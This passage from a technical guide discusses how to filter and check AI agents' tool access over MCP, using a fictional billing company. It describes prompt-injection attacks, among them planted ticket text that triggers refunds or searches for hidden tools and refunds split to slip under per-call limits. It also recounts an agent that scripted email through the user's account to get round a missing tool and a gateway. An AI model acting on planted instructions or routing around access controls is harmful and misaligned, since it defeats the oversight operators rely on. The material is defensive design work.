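$$L(c) = \{\, t \in T : R(t) \subseteq P(c) \,\}$$

In words, a tool appears only if the caller holds every permission it requires.

Marrowby's billing server has six tools, including `write_off_debt`. Suppose the support agent holds only `billing:read`, while the billing agent holds `billing:read`, `billing:search`, `billing:payments` and `billing:refund`.

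| Tool | Permissions it requires | Support agent's list | Billing agent's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | `billing:read` | Yes | Yes |
| `list_invoices` | `billing:read`, `billing:search` | No | Yes |
| `read_payment_status` | `billing:payments` | No | Yes |
| `issue_refund` | `billing:read`, `billing:refund` | No | Yes |
| `change_plan` | `billing:plan` | No | No |
| `write_off_debt` | `billing:read`, `billing:write-off` | No | No |

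The support agent gets one tool and the billing agent gets four. The support agent doesn't get `list_invoices` because it holds only one of the two permissions the tool requires.

If a developer adds a tool without stating its requirements, the formula gives every caller the tool, because $R(t)$ is then the empty set, which is a subset of every set. Marrowby could prevent this by not letting the server start until each tool has a stated requirement.

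If a broad permission such as `billing:admin` is meant to include all the others, the server has to expand it before comparing permissions. A server that only compared names would send an administrator an empty list. MCP's authorisation rules require servers to account for such hierarchies.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, applies this kind of rule in its own MCP server. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* explains that the server compares each tool's required scope with those in the token and silently removes the tools that don't match. The server also returns an error if a caller tries an action without the right scope. This second check matters because some tools include actions that need different scopes. For example, `okta_user_management` has one scope for reading and another for managing, but filtering the list can only show or hide the whole tool.

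A company can also choose which tools to list based on the caller's group membership. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that looks up the caller's groups in the company directory. The caller may be an unattended agent, an engineer, or the person whose chat message started the run. The gateway lists a tool if any of the caller's groups has access to it, so someone who still belongs to the groups of several old teams may get a very long list.

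### Why the list and the call both need a check

A shorter list doesn't stop anyone from calling the tools it leaves out. A `tools/call` request can contain any name, whether or not the client has fetched a list. The support agent might find the name `issue_refund` in an old ticket, or an outsider with the agent's token might guess it. If the billing server checks permissions only when it builds the list, the refund will go through.

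The gateway in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* uses the same code to list tools and to check calls. When a call arrives, it works out the caller's list again and looks for the tool there, so any change to the rules applies to both. In the printed code, calls to hidden tools and to made-up names get the same refusal, so the refusal doesn't confirm that a hidden tool exists.

Checking permissions only when a tool is called would protect the ledger, but it would let both of Marrowby's agents see the whole catalogue, including `write_off_debt`. The models could also waste calls on tools they aren't allowed to use. Filtering the list largely prevented this in the 507-tool experiment.

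GitHub's MCP server filters its tool list differently depending on the user's credential (GitHub, 2026). With a classic personal access token, the server hides the tools that the token's scopes don't cover. It shows every tool to a user with a fine-grained token and relies on GitHub's API to refuse calls the token doesn't permit. A fine-grained token can therefore produce a longer list than a classic one, even though its permissions are more precise. Showing every tool discloses little in GitHub's case because its tool definitions are public, but the definitions of Marrowby's finance tools are not.

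### Asking for permission when it is needed

An agent can get permissions as it needs them, because a refusal can specify the missing scope. Suppose a finance employee uses an assistant whose token has only `billing:read`. When its first refund request is refused, the client asks the employee to approve `billing:refund`, gets a new token and tries again. The Model Context Protocol security guide recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and adding others this way, partly because a thief can do less with a narrow token.

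This process conflicts with strict filtering. If the server hides `issue_refund` until the token includes `billing:refund`, the model won't normally call the tool, so the server won't ask the employee for consent. GitHub's remote server requests missing scopes on demand for users who log in through OAuth.

Marrowby could resolve the conflict by distinguishing the permissions a caller has from those it could obtain. The server would list a tool if the policy allowed the caller to obtain the required permissions, but run it only once the caller had them. The finance employee's assistant would then show `issue_refund` from the start. The support agent's list would stay short, because the policy doesn't let it obtain more permissions and it works without a person who could approve a request. MCP's rules let a client acting on its own behalf give up when a server refuses a call for lack of permissions.

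Permissions gained in this way tend to build up. The Model Context Protocol authorisation rules recommend that clients request their earlier scopes along with each new one, so that they don't lose old permissions. After a few months of varied work, the assistant's token could cover almost everything the employee can do. Marrowby could make the extra permissions expire each evening, but the employee would then have to approve them again the next day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, warns that too many approval requests lead people to grant broad, lasting permissions.

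A server can also cause clients to request too much access at the first login. If its initial refusal names no scopes, clients should request every scope the server publishes. The security guide therefore lists publishing every scope as a mistake. If Marrowby did so, outsiders would also learn that a permission called `billing:write-off` exists.

### Lists that reach the wrong caller or last too long

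A correct filter can fail if the software between the agent and the server stores its results carelessly. Different users may receive the same stored copy of a list marked "public", even if the original request needed a login.

Suppose a Marrowby developer copies `"cacheScope": "public"` from the specification's weather example. At 9:00 the billing agent requests its tool list, and a shared gateway stores the four definitions. At 9:02 the support agent requests its list, and the gateway sends it the same four. Nobody is likely to complain that the support agent received too many definitions. If the support agent had asked first, the billing agent would have lost its refund tool, and someone in finance would have complained.

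The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page recommends labeling lists that vary by user "private", which means each access token needs its own cached copy. It also forbids servers from relying on this label alone to control access.

After a permission is withdrawn, a stored list can keep showing the tool for a few minutes, as described earlier, but a token can preserve the old permission for much longer. Suppose the billing agent's host stores a tool list valid for five minutes and receives a token valid for an hour at 10:00, and Marrowby removes the agent's right to issue refunds at 10:01.

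| What the software relies on | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|
| The host's stored list | 10:05, unless a change notice arrives sooner |
| The scopes in the token | 11:00, when the token expires |
| Marrowby's policy, which the server looks up at each call | 10:01 |

The host may show `issue_refund` for longer than five minutes, because clients can keep using an expired list if they have trouble fetching a new one. But refunds continue until 11:00 only if the server trusts the token's scopes without checking the current policy, which the security guide lists as another common mistake.

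GitHub's local server has a milder version of the same problem. It checks the token's scopes only when it starts, according to a reply in the GitHub discussion *Token-bound PAT scope caching to prevent stale tool filtering decisions*. A user who narrows a token while the server is running may therefore still see the old tools, though according to the same reply the stale list doesn't affect what the token can do. GitHub's HTTP server checks scopes on every request.

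### One account for every agent

Filtering by caller works only if the server can tell callers apart. Suppose Marrowby's developers give the support agent and the billing agent the same service account. The account needs all four of the billing agent's permissions, so the support agent gets the same four tools, including `issue_refund`. The server has applied the formula correctly, but to the shared account's permissions instead of the support agent's. If a refund later looks suspicious, the server's log will show only the shared account, not which agent used it.

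A server can create the same confusion internally, for example by logging in to another service for one caller and reusing that login for whoever calls next. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this "caller identity confusion" in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They analysed 6,137 MCP servers and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure because authorisation was missing, or because the server stored and reused it across calls.

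That figure comes from a collection of software projects, some of which run on one person's computer and may have only one caller, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all servers leak one user's access to another. But the fault can be serious when others can connect. In a separate check of 87 popular projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

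A gateway can reintroduce the problem even when each agent has its own account. If it filters the lists but connects to the billing server with one powerful credential, the billing server can't check who made the original request. It has to trust the gateway, and anyone who steals that credential can bypass the filter.

The gateway can't pass the agent's token to the billing server, because MCP servers must accept only tokens meant for them. It can exchange that token for one that is valid at the billing server and still identifies the agent. Surapani and colleagues mention token exchange as a way to act on someone's behalf across services. The new token won't include the reason the agent needs access, however.

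### Sub-agents with more power than their parent

Suppose the billing agent starts a sub-agent to summarise last month's invoices. The sub-agent needs `billing:read` and `billing:search`, so it should get `read_invoice` and `list_invoices` but not `issue_refund`. Its permissions should be a subset of the billing agent's, limited to what its task requires.

Surapani and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text asking for a payment, and the agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without saying that the original job was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for making payments, so the payment service accepts the call. Filtering the sub-agent's list by its own credential wouldn't help, because that credential permits payments.

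The remedy is to derive the sub-agent's permissions from those of the agent that started it, and to narrow them at each step. Surapani and colleagues call this attenuation. They describe several token designs for it, but those made specifically for agents are early proposals, and tool servers would have to adopt them. Until then, Marrowby could create a few narrow accounts, such as one that can only read invoices, and have the host choose among them.

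Narrower tokens also reduce the savings from sharing lists. If the host gave the sub-agent the billing agent's stored list, the sub-agent would read the definition of `issue_refund` even though it couldn't call the tool. To avoid this, the host has to request a new list with the sub-agent's own token.

### Servers that don't identify their callers

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Without it, a server can't verify who is calling, so it has to show every caller the same list. It could read the client's name from the request, but any client can enter any name there, such as "billing agent".

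Servers on the user's own machine take their credentials from the environment, but they can still filter their lists. GitHub's local server does this at startup because it uses the same token for as long as it runs. Agents that share a running server also share its permissions, so Marrowby would have to start a separate copy, with a different credential, for each agent.

If a remote server has no authorisation and Marrowby can't change its code, a gateway in front of it can require a login and filter the list. The gateway is then the only check, and the server will still answer anyone who can connect to it directly.

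### A gateway that filters by policy

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers AgentCore Gateway, which can filter tool lists and check calls. Administrators write its policies in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that attaching a policy blocks everything by default. A `permit` rule makes exceptions, and a `forbid` rule overrides them.

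With this gateway, Marrowby could give its support agent small refunds again. A simplified rule might look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The team comes from the token, so the model can't change it. The model chooses the amount, and the gateway checks it against the limit before forwarding the call.

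When the agent asks for a list, there is no amount to compare. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the gateway therefore includes a tool if the policy would permit a call to it under any circumstances. If $a$ stands for the arguments and other details of a call, the rule becomes

$$L(c) = \{\, t \in T : \text{the policy permits } (c, t, a) \text{ for at least one } a \,\}$$

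The support agent would see `issue_refund` because a refund of 150 could succeed, but the gateway would refuse a call to refund 900. The agent would not see `change_plan` if no rule could permit it to use that tool.

A limit on each call doesn't limit the total across calls. A manipulated agent could split a refund of 900 into five refunds of 180, each of which the rule permits. AWS offers "temporal" policies that depend on earlier calls in the same session, but the client has to create the session identifier and send it with every request. An attacker who controlled the client could presumably start a new session for each refund. A cap in the billing server on total refunds per invoice would be harder to get around.

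The policy also leaves a gap because it covers only tools, and the gateway always allows requests for prompts and resources. If Marrowby's billing server offered its database schema as a resource, the support agent could read every table's name, however short its tool list was.

The *MCP authorization* page for agentgateway, an open-source alternative, describes rules based on the caller's token and the name of the tool, prompt or resource. The gateway's lists leave out anything the caller can't use. But the rules can't depend on a tool's arguments, which are available only in logs after the call. Marrowby could use agentgateway to hide the schema, but would have to enforce the refund limit in the billing server.

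Someone also has to write the rules correctly, and small edits can have surprising effects. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule makes an exception for limited-edition products. An administrator then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The edit looks stricter but permits more, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount. AWS provides software that compares two versions of a policy and reports which actions have become more permissive, but it can't determine whether the administrator intended the change.

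### Five levels of least privilege

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. The table applies them to Marrowby.

| Level | What it limits | Example at Marrowby |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The support agent's list leaves out `write_off_debt`. |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The agent can't issue a refund while answering a question about opening hours. |
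| Arguments | Which records, recipients or amounts a call can include | A refund can't exceed 200. |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | `read_invoice` leaves out the customer's bank details. |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent that summarises invoices can't issue refunds. |

A filtered list only controls which tools a caller sees. Surapani and colleagues criticise systems that stop there, because each remaining tool is as powerful as before. If the support agent can read any invoice in both ledgers, hiding five other tools does not protect those invoices.

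The levels come from a review of 89 sources, not from an experiment, so they don't show how much each one reduces harm. The researchers say the field has no agreed way to evaluate such controls. They want tests to count wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. By that standard, a filter that blocked every improper refund but also a quarter of the proper ones might be a poor choice for Marrowby.

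They also describe a trade-off in where to put the checks. Checks close to the data are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, which is another reason to check the refund limit in the billing server. But software close to the data has less information about the task, and may be able to identify only the credential used for the request.

Limits on individual tools can also miss what an agent learns by combining their results. An agent with access to tickets, invoices and payment records might work out which dental practices are close to bankruptcy, although no single tool reports it. Surapani and colleagues found only partial solutions, such as tracking where information came from or limiting the number of queries.

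Tailoring the tool list to each invocation is especially hard for a server that filters by caller. A support agent, for example, presents the same token whether a customer wants a refund or has forgotten a password, so it gets the same list of tools for both tickets.

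## Can an agent be shown only what its current task needs?

A tool list based on an agent's role has to cover every task the agent might get. Suppose Marrowby's support agent handles 1,000 tickets a month and 120 of them need a refund. The agent can see `issue_refund` while handling all 1,000, so text planted in one of the other 880 tickets could still get it to call the tool.

Researchers have built systems that limit an agent's access to what each task, or each step of a task, requires. Such a system has to predict what the agent will need, which is harder than looking up its role. If it allows too little, it blocks legitimate work.

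### Working out which tool comes next

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. Somebody first writes a contract for each tool, which states:

- the facts the tool needs before it can run
- the facts it produces
- its cost, normally 1
- its risk: low for tools that only read, medium for reversible changes, and high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move something of value
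- the authorisation facts that a medium- or high-risk tool requires

A fact here is only a label, such as `invoice_id`, which means that the agent has an invoice number. The software keeps a set $S$ of the facts established so far. Each task has a goal $G$, which is also a set of facts, and is complete when $S$ contains everything in $G$.

To decide what to show, the software looks for a route, meaning a sequence of tools that leads from $S$ to $G$. It gives each route $\pi$ a score and prefers the lowest:

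$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{t \in \pi} \big(\text{cost}(t) + \lambda \cdot \text{risk}(t)\big)$$

The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The operator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk. Suppose the agent could settle an overcharge with one high-risk refund, or with three low-risk steps that pass the case to finance. The refund scores $1 + 4\lambda$ and the longer route scores 3, so they tie when $\lambda$ is 0.5. At the researchers' default of 2, the refund scores 9, so the software picks the longer route.

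The software then chooses the visible tools as follows, and repeats the process after every call:

1. If $S$ already contains the whole goal, show nothing.
2. Otherwise, find the route with the lowest score.
3. Take the next tools on that route that can run now.
4. Remove any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts are missing from $S$.
5. If no tool is left, show the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do that, show no risky tool and ask for a person's help.

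Only a trusted source, such as a person's confirmation or a check in the company's own software, may establish an authorisation fact. A tool that copies text from an email or a web page may never establish one, because an attacker could have written the text.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a dental practice writes that Marrowby charged it twice for the same invoice, and the duplicate charge was 120. Marrowby lets its support agent issue refunds of up to 200, and has added a tool called `check_duplicate_charge`, which compares an invoice with the payment records. The contracts might look like this:

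| Tool | Needs | Produces | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | `ticket_id` | `invoice_id` | Low | None |
| `read_invoice` | `invoice_id` | `invoice_details` | Low | None |
| `check_duplicate_charge` | `invoice_details` | `duplicate_confirmed` | Low | None |
| `issue_refund` | `invoice_details` | `refund_issued` | High | `duplicate_confirmed` |
| `reply_to_ticket` | `refund_issued` | `reply_sent` | High | `refund_issued` |

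The goal is `refund_issued` and `reply_sent`. The agent starts with only a ticket number and sees one tool at a time:

| Step | Newest fact | Visible tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ticket_id` | `read_ticket` |
| 2 | `invoice_id` | `read_invoice` |
| 3 | `invoice_details` | `check_duplicate_charge` |
| 4 | `duplicate_confirmed` | `issue_refund` |
| 5 | `refund_issued` | `reply_to_ticket` |
| 6 | `reply_sent` | None |

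At step 3, the shortest route goes straight to `issue_refund`. The software hides that tool because nothing has confirmed the duplicate. That would leave the agent with no tools, so the software shows the one that can confirm the duplicate.

If the ticket also contains an instruction to deploy software, the agent reads it at step 1 but then has only `read_invoice`, so it can't call or describe the deployment tool.

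The method doesn't check arguments, though. The `duplicate_confirmed` fact doesn't specify an invoice, so a manipulated agent could refund the wrong invoice at step 4. Iyer and Suresh Babu list bad arguments among the problems their method leaves open. Marrowby's billing server would still have to check the invoice and the amount.

### How much step-by-step filtering prevented

The researchers tested their method on 182 tasks involving email, calendars and files, with about 100 tools. They designed 80 of the tasks to make a risky tool look useful before the agent was authorised to use it. They attacked each of those 80 with three versions of a planted instruction, making 240 attacks. A simple program stood in for the model and followed any planted instruction that called for a tool visible to it.

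| Tools the program could see | Medium- and high-risk tools in view, average per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% |
| The 10 that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next on the shortest route, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next on the route, with the risk checks | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five conditions. The 0% follows from the design, as in the experiment with 507 tools, because the program can't call a tool it can't see. Choosing tools by keyword hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because a tool that matches the request well can also be the one the attacker wants.

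The 25% depends on the mix of tasks the researchers built into their test. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the shortest route used a risky tool too early.

A low value of $\lambda$ made the method less useful but no less safe. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the program completed only 89% of the tasks and failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The route search kept choosing a risky shortcut, and the authorisation check kept hiding it.

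Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.6, produced the same drop from 25% to 0%. They used about 17% more tokens with the risk checks, partly because some tasks gained an authorisation step. However, the test software forced the models to pick a tool where it could, and the filter showed them very few tools, so they had little opportunity to refuse.

The researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they say the main gap is the lack of an independent benchmark. Some of their authorisations also look weak. For example, their contracts can treat reading an email as approval to delete it. Marrowby would want stronger evidence of approval before its agent paid out money.

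### Filling the gaps in the plan

Contracts take work to write, and somebody has to update them when a tool changes. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, rely on a single label for each tool. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that make lasting changes are high-risk. Before deployment, their software finds the agent's tools by reading its code and running it on test requests. While the agent works, it proposes the calls it wants to make at each step, and the filter responds according to the labels:

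- If every proposed call is low-risk, the agent keeps all its low-risk tools.
- If every call is high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the calls are mixed, the agent gets its low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

A second model then has to approve each high-risk call. It reads a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded in 24.3% of cases without the filter and 2.3% with it. When there was no attack, the filter raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 71.1% to 77.1%. The progress summary probably helped, because agents often got stuck repeating one call, and they completed fewer tasks when the researchers removed the summary. With the filter, each task took about 1.8 times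 as long and cost about twice as much.

Most of the remaining successful attacks used one instruction, which told the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time across 21 tasks, because opening a web page counted as low-risk. Only three to five of the other 606 attacks succeeded in any run. Labelling read-only tools low-risk leaves a serious gap for anyone worried about reconnaissance, which is mostly reading. With the default labels, Marrowby's agent would keep `search_tickets` and `read_customer` throughout a conversation about opening hours. Marrowby could label those tools high-risk, but the tested agent completed far fewer tasks when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk.

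#### Checking the exact call

To stop the refund from going to the wrong invoice, a system has to check the arguments as well as the tool. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, derive the permitted arguments from the task's wording. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task and a proxy sends it to every server. The process then has four stages:

1. A model on each server translates the text into a small program. The model has no access to outside data, so planted text in an email or a web page can't reach it.
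2. Ordinary software uses that program to work out which calls the server should expect and how to calculate each argument.
3. Servers sign the results they return, so the agent can't change a number on its way to another server.
4. A server runs any call that matches its expectation and asks the user about any that doesn't.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account. If the card company reports a balance of 1,200, the bank lets the agent pay that company 300. It asks the user before paying 301, or before paying 300 to anyone else.

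In the same way, a Marrowby employee could write "Refund the duplicate charge on invoice MB-2026-004417". The billing server would then accept a refund only for that invoice, and only for the amount in its own records.

The researchers wrote 634 calls that departed from their test tasks, and PAuth stopped all of them to ask the user. Of the 100 ordinary tasks, 71 ran without extra questions in their original wording, and 29 led to a question. One of those 29 was to update a rent payment, but the wording left out the new amount. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without extra questions. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model, and each server incurs its own translation cost.

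PAuth leaves the agent's tool list unchanged, so planted text could still get the agent to describe those tools. It also gives the servers more information, because each one receives the full text of the task.

#### Taking access away again

An agent may keep access to a tool after the step that required it. If `issue_refund` is still available after the refund, an instruction in the customer's next message could trigger a second refund. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws access when the reason for it ends. A written contract for each task sets out what the agent can use at the start, what it may request later, and when that extra access ends.

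In the main example, an agent is changing a timeout setting and can edit one file. It then asks for a second file, which the contract allows on request. PORTICO issues temporary handles, references that the agent must include in its calls to read or edit that file. The handles stop working when the tests pass. The agent can't extend its access by writing that it still needs the file, because PORTICO accepts events only from trusted software or an authenticated person.

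Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew access. In ten runs, both completed the task. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reread a file, while the other system allowed them all. In six further cases, a model received planted instructions to use old access for changing a file, altering a code repository or contacting an outside machine. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other system allowed them all.

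This protection made the agent less useful. In a set of 37 coding tasks, many of which needed something beyond the starting files, the success rates were:

| Access | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A fixed, fairly broad allow-list | 97% |
| A narrow starting list with no additions | 21% |
| A narrow starting list with temporary additions | 87% |

The benefit was also hard to see in ordinary work, because agents completed all 14 tasks on real software projects without a forbidden action, even with unrestricted access. In separate runs on such projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while a system that kept access open for the whole task completed all 42. Temporary access therefore makes most sense for tools that could do serious harm if the agent used them again.

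At Marrowby, the billing server could permit one refund on one invoice and withdraw the permission once it had recorded the payment, but the tool's definition would remain in the conversation.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents attempt more forbidden actions when they see a wider menu, with the same checks blocking those actions in both cases. In one set of tests, agents made 84 blocked attempts with the full menu and 67 with the narrower one. A smaller follow-up found the opposite, with 39 blocked attempts for the full menu and 48 for the narrower one. It is therefore unclear whether hiding options discourages agents from trying forbidden actions.

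### Who decides what the task needs

All these systems rely on something to define the task, and an attacker may be able to influence it:

| System | What determines access | Where planted text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and Suresh Babu | Written contracts and a goal | A tool that copies outside text might establish an authorisation fact. |
| Betser and colleagues | Risk labels and a model that reads a progress summary | The summary draws on tool results, which may contain planted text. |
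| Sharma and colleagues | The user's signed text, as a server's model translates it | The agent may add details from a file before the user signs. |
| Santos-Grueiro | A written contract and trusted events | The agent may request access that the contract allows but the task doesn't need. |

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested a weak point in their own method. When a planted instruction could establish an authorisation fact, attacks succeeded in 25% of trials, the same rate as without the risk checks. In the refund example, a customer could establish `duplicate_confirmed` by writing "your colleague has already confirmed this" if `read_ticket` could produce that fact from the ticket's text.

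PAuth's weak point is its assumption that users read every task carefully before they sign it. If a task refers to "the third email address in my contacts file", the agent can look up the address, put it into the task and highlight it for the user to confirm. An attacker who had changed the file would still need the user to approve the wrong address.

Marrowby's support desk has a more basic problem because each support ticket is both the request and the untrusted text. Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that an attacker can't change the task's goal, and PAuth assumes that the task comes from the user whose account is at stake. But if a model reads each ticket to choose a goal, anyone who asks for a refund can get the goal `refund_issued`. Then, even though the filter works correctly, only `check_duplicate_charge` protects the company's money. If an employee had to sign each task for PAuth, Marrowby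 would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

Marrowby can still limit the damage from a bad choice of goal. It could use a separate model to sort tickets, with no tools of its own and only five permitted answers, such as "refund" and "password". Planted text could then produce a wrong answer but couldn't invent a sixth category that included software deployment. The host should also choose from the tools that the caller's permissions already allow. If $L(c)$ is the list for caller $c$, and $V(c, k)$ is what the agent sees for task $k$, then the rule is

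$$V(c, k) \subseteq L(c)$$

With this rule, the worst mistake in sorting a ticket gives the agent what it would have had without any filtering by task.

The contracts need protection too. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), a follow-up by Iyer and Suresh Babu, argues that defenders should concentrate on the entries that state what each tool needs and produces. Those entries determine whether a tool is on the route, so a false one can matter more than a false risk label. Marrowby's staff should therefore write the contracts themselves instead of accepting them from a server's vendor.

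### What wrong refusals cost

Suppose Marrowby's filter wrongly hides `issue_refund` in 10% of the 120 tickets that need it. Twelve customers a month then wait for a person. Staff spend 48 minutes on those refunds, at four minutes each, and the filter hides the tool in 880 conversations where nobody needed it. Most companies would accept that trade. It would be much worse for an agent that needs a different mix of tools for almost every request, because the errors would affect most of its work.

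An agent that can't find the right tool may also look for another way to finish, as Anthropic's research model did. Marrowby should therefore keep `escalate_ticket` visible at every step, even when it isn't on the route. The agent could then escalate a request that the plan didn't anticipate, such as when a customer asks for a refund and then mentions a lost password.

The choice of goal can also cause refusals. If Marrowby defined the goal as "complaint settled", both a refund and a referral to finance would achieve it. With $\lambda$ at 2, the software would always choose the low-risk referral, and the agent would never see the refund tool. Marrowby might take weeks to notice, because nothing would fail and every ticket would end up with a person.

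A company could start with step-by-step filtering for the few tools that move money, delete data or send information outside the company. It would have to write contracts for those tools and for the checks that authorise them, but ordinary reading tools could stay on the role's list. Filtering only those few tools would do little against an agent that is only mapping the company's systems, so tools that read sensitive records need step-by-step filtering too.

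### Tool search finds tools without restricting them

Deferred loading also gives an agent only a few tools at first, but it does this to save space in the model's context and doesn't limit what the agent may use.

Anthropic's version is called tool search. The developer sends all the tool definitions to Anthropic's API and marks some of them as deferred. At first, Claude's context contains only the search tool and any tools that weren't deferred. When Claude needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools, using either a text pattern or ordinary words. The API returns up to five matches by default and adds their full definitions to the conversation, so Claude can call them.

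The saving can be large. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an example with more than 50 MCP tools. Before the agent began work, its context held about 77,000 tokens with everything loaded and about 8,700 with tool search. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but its totals give a slightly larger one:

$$1 - \frac{8{,}700}{77{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

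The current documentation, Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, gives the typical saving as "over 85 percent", which is consistent with both figures.

Tool search can also help a model choose the right tool, because the model has fewer similar ones to confuse. In Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, and the newer one gained much less. Anthropic still warns that accuracy falls once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools available, but doesn't give scores for its current models.

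*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for another company's model and a different search method, which predicts the next tool from sequences of calls that agents have made before. Showing GPT-5.4 only 5 of 128 tools at each step improved its choice of tool by 4.7 percentage points and cut its input by 80%. When the model carried out whole tasks by itself, it succeeded as often as with the full list and used 61% less input per step. The method improved accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of four models and six test environments. So showing fewer tools still saves input with newer models, but the gain in accuracy varies and may not lead to more completed tasks.

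#### Why a deferred tool is still available

Anthropic says the saving comes "while maintaining access to your full tool library", so a deferred tool is hidden only until the model searches for it. Suppose Marrowby connects all its servers, including payroll, to one host and defers everything except the helpdesk tools, which keeps the support agent's context short. An attacker then plants an instruction in a ticket, telling the agent to find a tool that changes bank details. The agent searches, the API returns `change_bank_details`, and the agent can call it if its credential allows.

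A search tool may even make this easier. Given a list of 200 definitions, the model has to pick out the useful one, but with a search it can find that tool by describing the purpose. Iyer and Suresh Babu's experiment is consistent with this, since every attack succeeded under keyword matching even though the program saw only ten tools.

The default of five results isn't a security limit, because the model can raise it to as many as 10,000 for a single search. Developers can defer at most 10,000 tools, so one broad search could return the whole catalogue.

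The model may also receive information about tools before it searches. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's kit for building agents, and Anthropic says the agent receives a summary of the available tools. It also suggests listing the kinds of tools in the system prompt to guide the model's searches. At Marrowby, such a list might include the word "payroll".

#### Giving the search the same filter as the list

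The search should cover only the tools that the caller may use. In Anthropic's API, the developer can do this by leaving the other definitions out of the request. The search can't return a tool whose definition is missing, and if a developer's own search software names one, the API rejects the request. Marrowby's host would first work out which tools the support agent may use, then send only those definitions. It could defer any of those. The servers would still have to check each call.

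A gateway that runs its own search, like MuleSoft's, often holds one catalogue for all callers, so it has to apply the caller's permissions before it picks the best matches. Suppose a support agent is allowed to use `read_payment_status` and searches for "payment", but five finance tools it isn't allowed to use rank higher. If the gateway picks the top five before removing the forbidden tools, the agent gets nothing and may conclude that no suitable tool exists.

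As with error messages, the gateway should give the same empty result for a forbidden tool as for one that doesn't exist.

Tool search does have one advantage for defenders, which is that the conversation record shows each search and the words the model used. If an agent instead loads every definition at the start, the record doesn't show which tools it was looking for. A support agent that searches for payroll tools while answering a question about opening hours is worth investigating. Anthropic recommends monitoring which tools Claude discovers to improve their descriptions, and Marrowby could use the same records to look for misuse.

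Tools that the agent finds stay loaded for later turns. In Anthropic's agent kit, they remain until the software condenses that part of the conversation to save space. If Marrowby used one long conversation for many tickets, the agent could still see a refund tool it found for one customer while helping the next. Starting a new conversation for each ticket avoids this.

Withdrawing a tool halfway through a conversation is harder. Anthropic tells developers to send the same definitions with every request, and the API returns an error if the conversation refers to a tool whose definition is missing. If Marrowby removed `issue_refund` from the request right after a refund, the agent would probably fail before it could tell the customer. It would be simpler to keep the definition until the ticket closes and have the billing server refuse a second refund.

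## What can an agent still reach when a tool is hidden?

An employee wanted an AI agent to send an email, but the company hadn't given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through the mail program on the employee's computer, using the employee's own account. Michael Forrester of Accenture told this story at the Linux Foundation's MCP Dev Summit in Toronto in October 2026. Greenberg retold it the following month in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*.

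Forrester did not regard this as a security violation, because the agent used only what was already available on an approved machine. The employee could have sent the same message by hand. But a company that leaves out the email tool to keep agents from sending mail should expect that they can still send it by other means.

A gateway can enforce an allow-list or filter only on requests that pass through it, and the script's message didn't. In *Governing MCP for a Workforce the Size of a City*, Forrester recommends a gateway as "the single path between agents and tools", but also lists "the paths agents find around the control plane" among the things that break in a large organisation.

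### Five effects that outlasted their tools

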